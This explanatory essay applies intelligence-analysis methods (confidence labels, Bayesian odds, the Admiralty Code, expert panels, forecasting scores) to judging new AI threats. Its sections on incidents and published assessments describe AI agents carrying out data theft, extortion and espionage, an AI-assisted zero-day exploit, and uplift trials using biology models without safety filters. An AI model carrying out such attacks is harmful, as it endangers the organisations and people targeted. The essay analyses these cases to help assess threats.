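The 2019 ODNI paper calls it nonsense to forecast, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, and a simple calculation supports this. An analyst who starts with no opinion, or Beta(1,1), and sees only cases that favour one answer needs 18 of them to reach a probability of 95%, so thin evidence alone cannot produce near-certainty.

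Future estimates must average out to today's, which also limits how likely an extreme estimate is to change much. If today's estimate is 95%, the chance that new information will lower it to 50% or below is at most 10%. If that chance were higher, the average would be below 95% even if every other result raised the estimate to 100%. For an estimate of 70%, the chance can be as high as 60%. An analyst who says "almost certainly" therefore contradicts herself if she also expects a good chance of a large revision.

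But an analyst can also be nearly certain because of what she knew before she looked at the case. The reversed example would read: "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no sources in Sylvania." This makes sense, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. An agency that bases its labels on sources would be right to write "low", while one that bases them on responsiveness might write "high", since a single new report would probably not change the estimate much. The original example sounds absurd largely because invasions are rare, and nobody should forecast one for tomorrow at 95% without strong evidence about this particular case.

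In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave George W. Bush something close to the supposedly nonsensical pairing of near-certainty with low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that he told Bush a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But the agency could not find the other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium, so he could give the judgement only "low confidence". Hayden gave no number, so we cannot know that he meant 95%. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, and that low confidence made a strike very hard to justify. The reactor was also years from producing material for a weapon, so there was little harm in waiting, though Israel bombed it later that year. From the label, Bush could see gaps in the evidence that the near-certainty alone would have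 hidden.

Analysts can sometimes avoid pairing a high probability with low confidence by claiming less. Evidence too thin for "almost certainly" may support "more likely than not" with higher confidence. Climate researchers still disagree about how to formalise this trade-off between confidence and precision. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend a scheme for the IPCC that would make confidence judgements more usable in decisions, against a critic who recommended that the panel not adopt it.

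A low-confidence 50% is usually reasonable. An analyst with no opinion starts there, and it leaves the most room for movement, since the next report could in principle take the estimate to 0 or 100%. It is odd when background knowledge supports a different estimate. An analyst with no sources in Sylvania who put the chance of an invasion tomorrow at 50% would be ignoring how rare invasions are, and should say something far below 1%. People also tend to say "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama did this when he settled on even odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. A plain average of four of the estimates he heard (40, 60, 80 and 95%) is 69%.

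## How is thin evidence about a new AI threat weighed?

The CIA watched the Abbottabad compound for months before Obama had to decide what to do about it. An analyst judging a new AI threat may have only an incident or two, a company's report, a test score, a trial with volunteers and a trend line. Each kind of evidence supports different claims, and much bad analysis comes from using one kind to support a claim that only another could establish.

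### Incidents and the companies that report them

An observed incident is the best proof that something can happen. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made public in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In the second, which Anthropic reported in November, a Chinese state-sponsored group spied on government agencies and technology companies, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

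The first case showed that a weak hacker could do this with AI. But two cases cannot show how many other people have tried or how often they fail, because failed and unnoticed attempts rarely become case studies.

Companies made both incidents public, and their reports are limited by what each company can see. An AI company can read what users ask its own model to do, which the victims of an attack cannot, but it cannot see what people do with a rival's model or one they run on their own computers. A security company can examine the damaged machines but often cannot tell whether AI wrote the code. Both kinds of company choose which cases to publish, and both have products to sell. Anthropic's report is therefore strong evidence that the spying campaign happened and that the model did much of the work. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 80 to 90%, which outsiders cannot check without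 the company's records, and it provides almost no evidence of how common such campaigns are.

### Tests of models and trials with people

A capability test scores a model's answers to fixed tasks. By 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Such a score supports the claim that the model can supply the knowledge to someone who asks for it well, but that person may still be unable to use it. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report, the work of more than 100 experts, on an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world usefulness or risk. Jackson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the thresholds at which AI companies would treat a model as a serious cyber risk, many of which rely on capability tests alone. Low scores can also mislead, because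 testers who write poor instructions or give the model no tools may miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

Uplift trials measure people instead of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" in AI safety research as the increase in what a person can do because of access to AI, with particular attention to whether that increase creates or adds to a risk. Researchers usually compare the results of a group given AI and the internet with those of a group given only the internet.

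*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. Those in the AI group could use leading models from three companies, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

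Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant uplift, but it did not show that AI was useless, because there were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubling them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model that they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect on work of this kind, but it does little to distinguish no effect from a doubling.

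Trials on computers have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and coding tasks. According to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The two results are compatible because a correct answer is enough to complete a computer task, while laboratory work also requires keeping cells alive. The laboratory volunteers also had trouble getting good answers. On one task the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

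The same comparison lists several smaller studies. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. The results of a ten-person laboratory pilot in 2025 leaned towards AI, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. A trial of two Anthropic models gave ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. An analyst who relied on only one of these studies could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they picked.

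Even a large trial may recruit people who differ from real threat actors. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that a representative group of participants is probably impossible to find, and notes that real threats may come from groups rather than individuals. A student who takes part for pay may give up sooner than a determined criminal, or may be far more able.

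### Trends

Analysts often have to extend a trend to judge what will be possible next year, which works best over short periods and with many measurements of the thing that matters. Jackson and colleagues see a turning point in the two Anthropic cases. They argue that in less than a year the threat moved from AI that helps individuals to AI agents that carry out complex attacks largely by themselves. They may well be right about the direction, but they are comparing a criminal with limited skills to a state-sponsored group, so part of the difference may come from who was using the model. Two cases from one company are also very little evidence for a trend.

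Longer projections are weaker still. According to Computer Weekly, the international safety report describes a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI capabilities as all plausible by 2030. Analysts whose judgement about AI threats in 2030 depends on one of these paths should state that path as an assumption.

### Grading a source with a letter and a number

Intelligence agencies have a formal method for grading a single report, which they use before anyone writes a judgement. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and it is known as the Admiralty Code or NATO system. A letter grades the source and a number grades the information:

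| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent. A trusted informant who passes on an implausible rumour might get A5, and a known liar whose story matches what other sources say might get E1. A confidence label applies to a judgement, which may rest on many reports that each have their own code. Even an A1 report can be weak support for a judgement if it deals with a slightly different question. The seized messages in the earlier example, for instance, were genuine but concerned an old software flaw.

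New threats tend to come with new sources, and the code helps least with these. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version that bases the letter entirely on a source's earlier reporting. A source with no history must get an F, which, according to the document, does not necessarily mean that the source is untrustworthy. A careful laboratory publishing its first report on AI misuse and an anonymous newcomer to a criminal forum would both get an F. The analyst has to distinguish them by other means, such as asking how each could know what it claims and what it gains if people believe it.

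The psychologists Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who have examined the code for NATO, object to its vague wording, which leaves each user to decide how often "usually" is. They suggest that analysts work through a list of questions about each report. Experiments give their doubts some support. In the 1960s, researchers found that people assigning the codes mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, so the second grade added little to the first. In a 1975 study, US army captains chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, going by the codes attached to reports about them. The captains later gave a probability for each code, and in a third of cases the probabilities contradicted the earlier choice or did not distinguish between the camps.

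A more recent experiment asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information that carried various codes. They rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, which makes sense because the number describes the information itself. But they rated A5 information as more trustworthy. The analysts therefore ranked the two codes in opposite orders for accuracy and trustworthiness, though a manager might use those words interchangeably in an instruction. A group of 175 members of the public also rated A5 information as more trustworthy, but rated the two codes about equally for accuracy.

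One criticism has not held up so well. An earlier study suggested that people are less consistent when they rate a mismatched code such as A5 twice than when they rate a matching one such as A1. The newer experiment found that this result probably came from how the earlier study scored errors. None of these experiments tested whether judgements built on well-graded reports prove right more often.

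### One report or two?

Under an older NATO standard, a report received a 1 if other sources confirmed it. Repetition is easy to mistake for confirmation, and the effect of this mistake is clear in the odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a gang has built a working AI tool for breaking into banks at 20%. The odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A security company then reports that the tool exists. Based on the company's record, she thinks it would publish such a report 80% of the time if the tool were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The report is four times as likely if the tool is real, so she multiplies the odds by four. The new odds are 4 to 4, or a 50% chance.

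If a second company with the same record examines different victims and independently reaches the same conclusion, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second company only summarised the first company's report, its summary would be equally likely whether or not the tool was real, so she multiplies by one and stays at 50%.

Counting copies as evidence goes wrong very quickly. Five articles that all repeat one report would take a careless analyst from 20% to 99.6%.

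Often she cannot tell whether the second report is a copy. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it is, and that a copy would certainly have appeared whether or not the tool is real. The second report then had a 90% chance of appearing if the tool is real (the average of 100% and 80%) and a 60% chance if it is not (the average of 100% and 20%). She multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 60%. The same doubt should also leave her with low confidence in that 60%, because one telephone call to the second company would move it to 50% or 80%.

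The two Anthropic cases show how easily this can happen with AI. Somebody could read about the November campaign in the company's report, in the paper by Jackson and colleagues and in a dozen news stories, and still have only Anthropic's account of it. Agreement among specialists who have read the same report also rests on that single source.

Asking analysts to list their evidence does not stop them from counting the same information twice. In one experiment, people used a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They tended to treat two clues that always agreed as separate evidence, and the tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the links between uncertain facts, with probabilities attached to each link.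 Such a diagram can link two reports to one origin so that the calculation counts it only once, but someone must first find out that the reports share that origin.

### Evidence that ages

Findings about what AI cannot do become outdated sooner than findings about what it can do. If someone shows that a freely downloadable model can write working attack code, the finding stays true because nobody can recall every copy, although software companies may fix the flaws the code exploited. A finding that models cannot do something may be outdated by the next release. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the models it tested were about six months old or older when the results appeared.

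Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that AI greatly helps novices in a laboratory, and that a disappointing trial is three times as likely if it does not. Such a result would lower her estimate to 25%. If a year later she sees an even chance that the newest models are so different that the trial no longer applies, her estimate for them should rise to about 38%, halfway between 25% and 50%. Her confidence should also fall, because a new trial could change her estimate substantially. In the UK government's rating, old information weakens the information base, and the speed of change also counts under complexity and volatility.

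### Cases that nobody could have seen

Analysts often write that they have seen no evidence of a threat. How much that should lower the probability depends on whether anyone would have seen evidence if the threat were real. If AI had helped a gang black out a whole country, the world would know, so the lack of a known case is strong evidence that it has not happened. But people who receive fraudulent emails usually cannot tell whether AI wrote them, so a lack of complaints about AI is very weak evidence that it isn't being used. According to Computer Weekly, the international safety report found that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited for the vast majority of AI risks.

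The odds method also covers this. The table uses a starting belief of 50% that something is already happening and an assumed false-report rate of zero if it is not.

| Chance that someone would have seen and reported it | Estimate after no reports |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

In the top row, silence should lower the probability a great deal, and it may even justify high confidence in the lower figure. In the bottom row, it should not change the probability at all. The estimate there rests entirely on what the analyst believed beforehand, and she should signal this by stating low confidence. If she does not know whether anyone was in a position to notice, and thinks a 90% and a 10% chance of detection are equally likely, her estimate is 33%. Her confidence should be low because learning more about who was watching could move the estimate to 9% or 47%.

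No row in the table goes above 50%. Silence is at least as likely when nothing is happening as when something is, so a lack of reports should never raise an analyst's estimate above where it started, even if she thinks the attackers are good at hiding. That belief only moves her down the table, towards her starting estimate.

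## When does agreement among experts justify more confidence?

Analysts with little evidence about a threat often consult specialists. If the specialists agree, analysts may be tempted to raise their confidence label, and some organisations have rules that tie higher confidence to expert agreement.

The IPCC, the climate panel, is the most open about how it uses expert agreement to grade confidence. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings and is reported on a five-level scale from very low to very high. The ratings don't determine the confidence level, so assessors still need judgement, especially when agreement is high but evidence is limited, as with many judgements about AI threats. In such cases, experts may agree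 because the theory is simple, or because they share an assumption that nobody has tested.

The IPCC also warns its authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it. It suggests that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts.

US intelligence agencies reach agreement on National Intelligence Estimates by negotiation. A drafter circulates a text, agency representatives review it together, and an agency that cannot accept a judgement may record its dissent. This process catches mistakes when a representative knows that a source is bad, but it also favours wording that everyone can accept. Kent's colleagues all approved "a serious possibility" but had very different odds in mind. Most of the agencies behind the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons agreed on conclusions that proved wrong.

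The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to keep experts from negotiating their answers. Participants answer questions separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Nobody has to defer to a famous professor or defend a position in public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies about the future of AI, all from 2014 to 2024. The repeated rounds help most when people disagreed only because they had read a question differently. But after the first round the answers are no longer independent, so a panel may converge because its members learned something or because they moved toward the majority view.

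### How many opinions does a panel hold?

Agreement is evidence because several people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose three specialists are each right 70% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, and an analyst starts at even odds. If all three say yes and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, that chance is still 70%.

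Real panels fall somewhere in between. When someone averages the estimates of *n* experts, this formula gives the effective number of independent opinions:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if one expert's error does not help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average typically strays from the truth. If the errors are unrelated, averaging *n* estimates divides the variance by *n*. Any correlation adds a shared component to the variance that does not shrink as more experts join.

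With 272 experts and *r* at 0.3, the effective number is 272 / 82.3, or about 3.3. Adding more experts could never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 experts | 34 experts | 272 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 34 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Ten experts with different training and data (*r* = 0.1) are worth more than 272 who think alike (*r* = 0.3). The formula assumes that all the experts are equally skilled and that every pair is equally correlated, which is never quite true. A larger problem is that *r* measures how correlated the experts' errors are, so an analyst needs outcomes to calculate it. Nobody can do that for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, and 0.3 is only an illustration. An analyst can still ask whether the experts formed their views before talking to one another, whether they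 use different data, and whether they have been wrong on different occasions.

Adding weaker forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between professional human forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points per question behind them.

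### When an average is too cautious

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both began with a 5% chance of war. One moved to 30% after learning of arms imports, and the other moved to 40% after learning of air force exercises. The average is 35%, but combining the two facts gives 84%. The arms imports multiplied the first analyst's odds by about 8, and the exercises multiplied the second's by about 13, so applying both to the starting odds of 1 to 19 gives about 5.4 to 1. This assumes that the two facts are connected only through the possibility of war.

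Each forecaster stays cautious because she doesn't know everything the others know, and a plain average preserves that caution even though the group as a whole knows more. People who combine forecasts therefore sometimes push the average towards 0 or 100%, which they call extremising. One common method raises the odds of the average to a power above 1. For example, an average of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

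The adjustment is wrong for people who share their sources. If both analysts had learned only of the arms imports and interpreted them differently, there would be no second fact to add, and 35% would be a sensible summary. If five specialists all say 70% after reading the same company's report on an AI-run attack, squaring the odds would count that report more than once and make the combined estimate too confident.

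The mechanical version can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Squaring the odds of 35% gives 22%, although the two analysts' combined evidence justified 84%. The method moves estimates away from 50%, so it lowered this one, even though the evidence had raised each analyst's estimate from 5%. Most forecasts of disaster start from low numbers, so anyone who extremises them without asking where the forecasters started may understate a danger that the group has good reason to fear.

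### The MIT survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks, from fraud to weapons. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw histograms of the panel's answers and other members' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of these experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

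For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for the five risks it rated most severe overall.

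| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

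Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with pragmatic efforts, it was at least 5% for all 24.

The panel's size adds less weight to these figures than it seems to. Experts rated only risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 ratings. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3, a group of either size would be worth just over three independent opinions. The intervals in the table indicate only how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts. If the whole field shares a mistaken assumption, an interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

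The sample may also over-represent worried experts. The researchers could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts took part. Others volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers. Specialists may also be especially worried about their own subject.

Experts who give the same answer may have different outcomes in mind. One may give a 20% chance of catastrophe while thinking of $100 billion lost to fraud and failed systems, and another may give the same figure while thinking of an engineered pandemic. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because estimates already put the damage from some risks above that.

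Saeri and colleagues found that the panel disagreed most sharply over how likely a catastrophe was, though they set no formal test of consensus for those probabilities. For the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, made on five-point scales, they counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Consensus on these ratings was common only at the extremes. The panel reached it in 81% of the cases in which the median expert called a group "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but in only 14% of those in which the median was "moderately vulnerable".

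Experts also largely agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear the main responsibility. Whether someone should take responsibility is mostly a question of values, as the researchers point out. No later event could prove the panel right or wrong about it, so this agreement is no reason to trust the panel's probabilities.

A heading on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web summary of the study, presents the 10% figure as a fact about the 18 risks. The paper more carefully describes its numbers as panel averages that "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The probabilities would rate low confidence on the IPCC's grid, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The ranking is also fragile, since the average severity of the top five risks differs by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

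### How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. From June to October they made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and debate barely narrowed the gap.

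Nobody can score those two numbers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. The table shows how much probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
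| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress every time. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

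The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate, but perhaps not because they knew more about AI. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have expected faster technical change in general, which would have made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

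The median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, as expected when some errors cancel out. But it did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk, so these scores cannot be used to choose between the risk estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

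### The biological risk survey

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Their answers implied that the risk would be two to five times as high. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year.

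The experts mostly agreed on the date, expecting AI to pass the test in about 2030 or later, but a model had already passed it in early 2025. Nobody can yet check their estimate of the increase in risk. Even if the risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in the next twelve months, so a year without one would be almost no evidence against the figure. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage, is a better reason to doubt that good answers on a test mean a fivefold increase in risk. Still, anyone who accepted the panel's answers should have raised their estimate of the risk as soon as the model passed the test.

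### The continuing panel

The institute has surveyed a larger panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions ask for a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers can separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Each accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and the median alone shows neither.

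One question asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports 20.4% for the median expert and 20.5% for the median superforecaster, a match that looks like strong corroboration. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

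The question is still unsettled because it follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require at least two years between publication and acceptance. If the institute accepts the solution by 2030, the 20.4% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.63, and the 40% forecast from Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, would score 0.36. Mayland had also read the two-year rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%.

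The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) found that panel members with high forecasts often cited the same remark. The more accurate forecasters therefore also relied on a shared source. It moved their forecasts in the right direction, although a different company solved one first.

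A later forecast looked outdated even sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

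Panel results also need careful reading because members are sometimes asked to forecast one another's judgments. One early question asked which of three AI progress scenarios the average panel member would say the world was in by 2030. An expert may expect rapid progress and still doubt that colleagues will call it that. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had not reported the question properly, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

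### What defenders of expert surveys answer

The four AI questions that forecasters missed in the 2022 tournament all depended on how quickly language models improved, and the forecasters answered before ChatGPT existed. Their defenders can therefore fairly object that these were not four separate failures. The formula for opinions also applies to questions. If the errors on the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, they would amount to 1.6 independent tests, far too few to conclude that experts always underestimate AI.

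Forecasts over shorter periods have also done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey medians for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on the benchmark most relevant to cyber threats, a test of hacking skill called Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low.

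Surveys should also be compared with the alternatives. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Extending a trend worked as well as asking either group, but a new threat may have no trend to extend. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over proven forecasters because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated.

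Whether experts still underestimate AI progress depends partly on what they are forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on test scores have overstated what AI can do in real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research tasks that AI completed reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both can be right, because the tests use tidy tasks that a program can mark and real work is messier. Most forecasts with known outcomes concern tests and prizes, so they are weak evidence of how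 well experts predict what criminals or states will do with the same systems.

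## How do published assessments of AI threats state their confidence?

The forecasting panels gave percentages, but companies and governments that warn the public about AI threats mostly use words, and not all the same ones. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a spying campaign in which Anthropic's own model did most of the work. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, included a section on AI. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had used AI to attack through an unknown software flaw. In June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence), warned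 business leaders that they had little time. Anthropic published more cases in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

The table takes one judgement from each.

| Issuer | Claim | Likelihood term | Confidence label | Stated basis | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign | None | "High" in the web summary, none in the full report | None in either | Not stated |
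| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | AI's impact on all industries and domains will increase in the coming years | None ("will") | None | Examples of current uses | Not stated |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Criminals used an AI model to help find and exploit the flaw | "Likely", later removed | High | Style and content of the attack code | Not stated |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | Frontier AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months | None ("anticipated") | None | None | Not stated |
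| Anthropic, September 2026 | A Russian espionage actor matches a group already known to the public | None ("consistent with") | None | The operator's language, methods and targets | Not stated |

### Google and the unknown software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when attackers first use it. Google found a script that exploited one, written for criminals who were planning to attack many victims at once. The script let someone with a valid password skip the second login step on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

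SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* quotes Google's finding as first published. Google had "high confidence that the actor likely leveraged an AI model" to help find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. *Google* (Pan, 2026), a newspaper story about the same report, has the same wording.

"High confidence" and "likely" belong to different scales. ICD 203 bars US intelligence agencies from combining them in one sentence, but it doesn't apply to Google. Google's use of both could mean that it saw a 55 to 80% chance that the criminals used AI and had good evidence for that estimate. It could also mean that Google was nearly sure and added "likely" out of caution. A reader should expect between a fifth and nearly half of such claims to be wrong under the first meaning, and very few under the second.

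Google then removed "likely" from the sentence. The word is missing from a copy of the report from early June, which has no note of an edit. The new version no longer mixes the scales, but it gives a confidence level without a probability, the same fault Friedman and Zeckhauser found in the 2007 Iran estimate. Google did not say whether new information prompted the change. Its short announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, uses only "we believe". SiliconANGLE (2026) called the finding "the first confirmed case of its kind" on the day the report came out, so readers who followed the story could have met the same finding at four different strengths.

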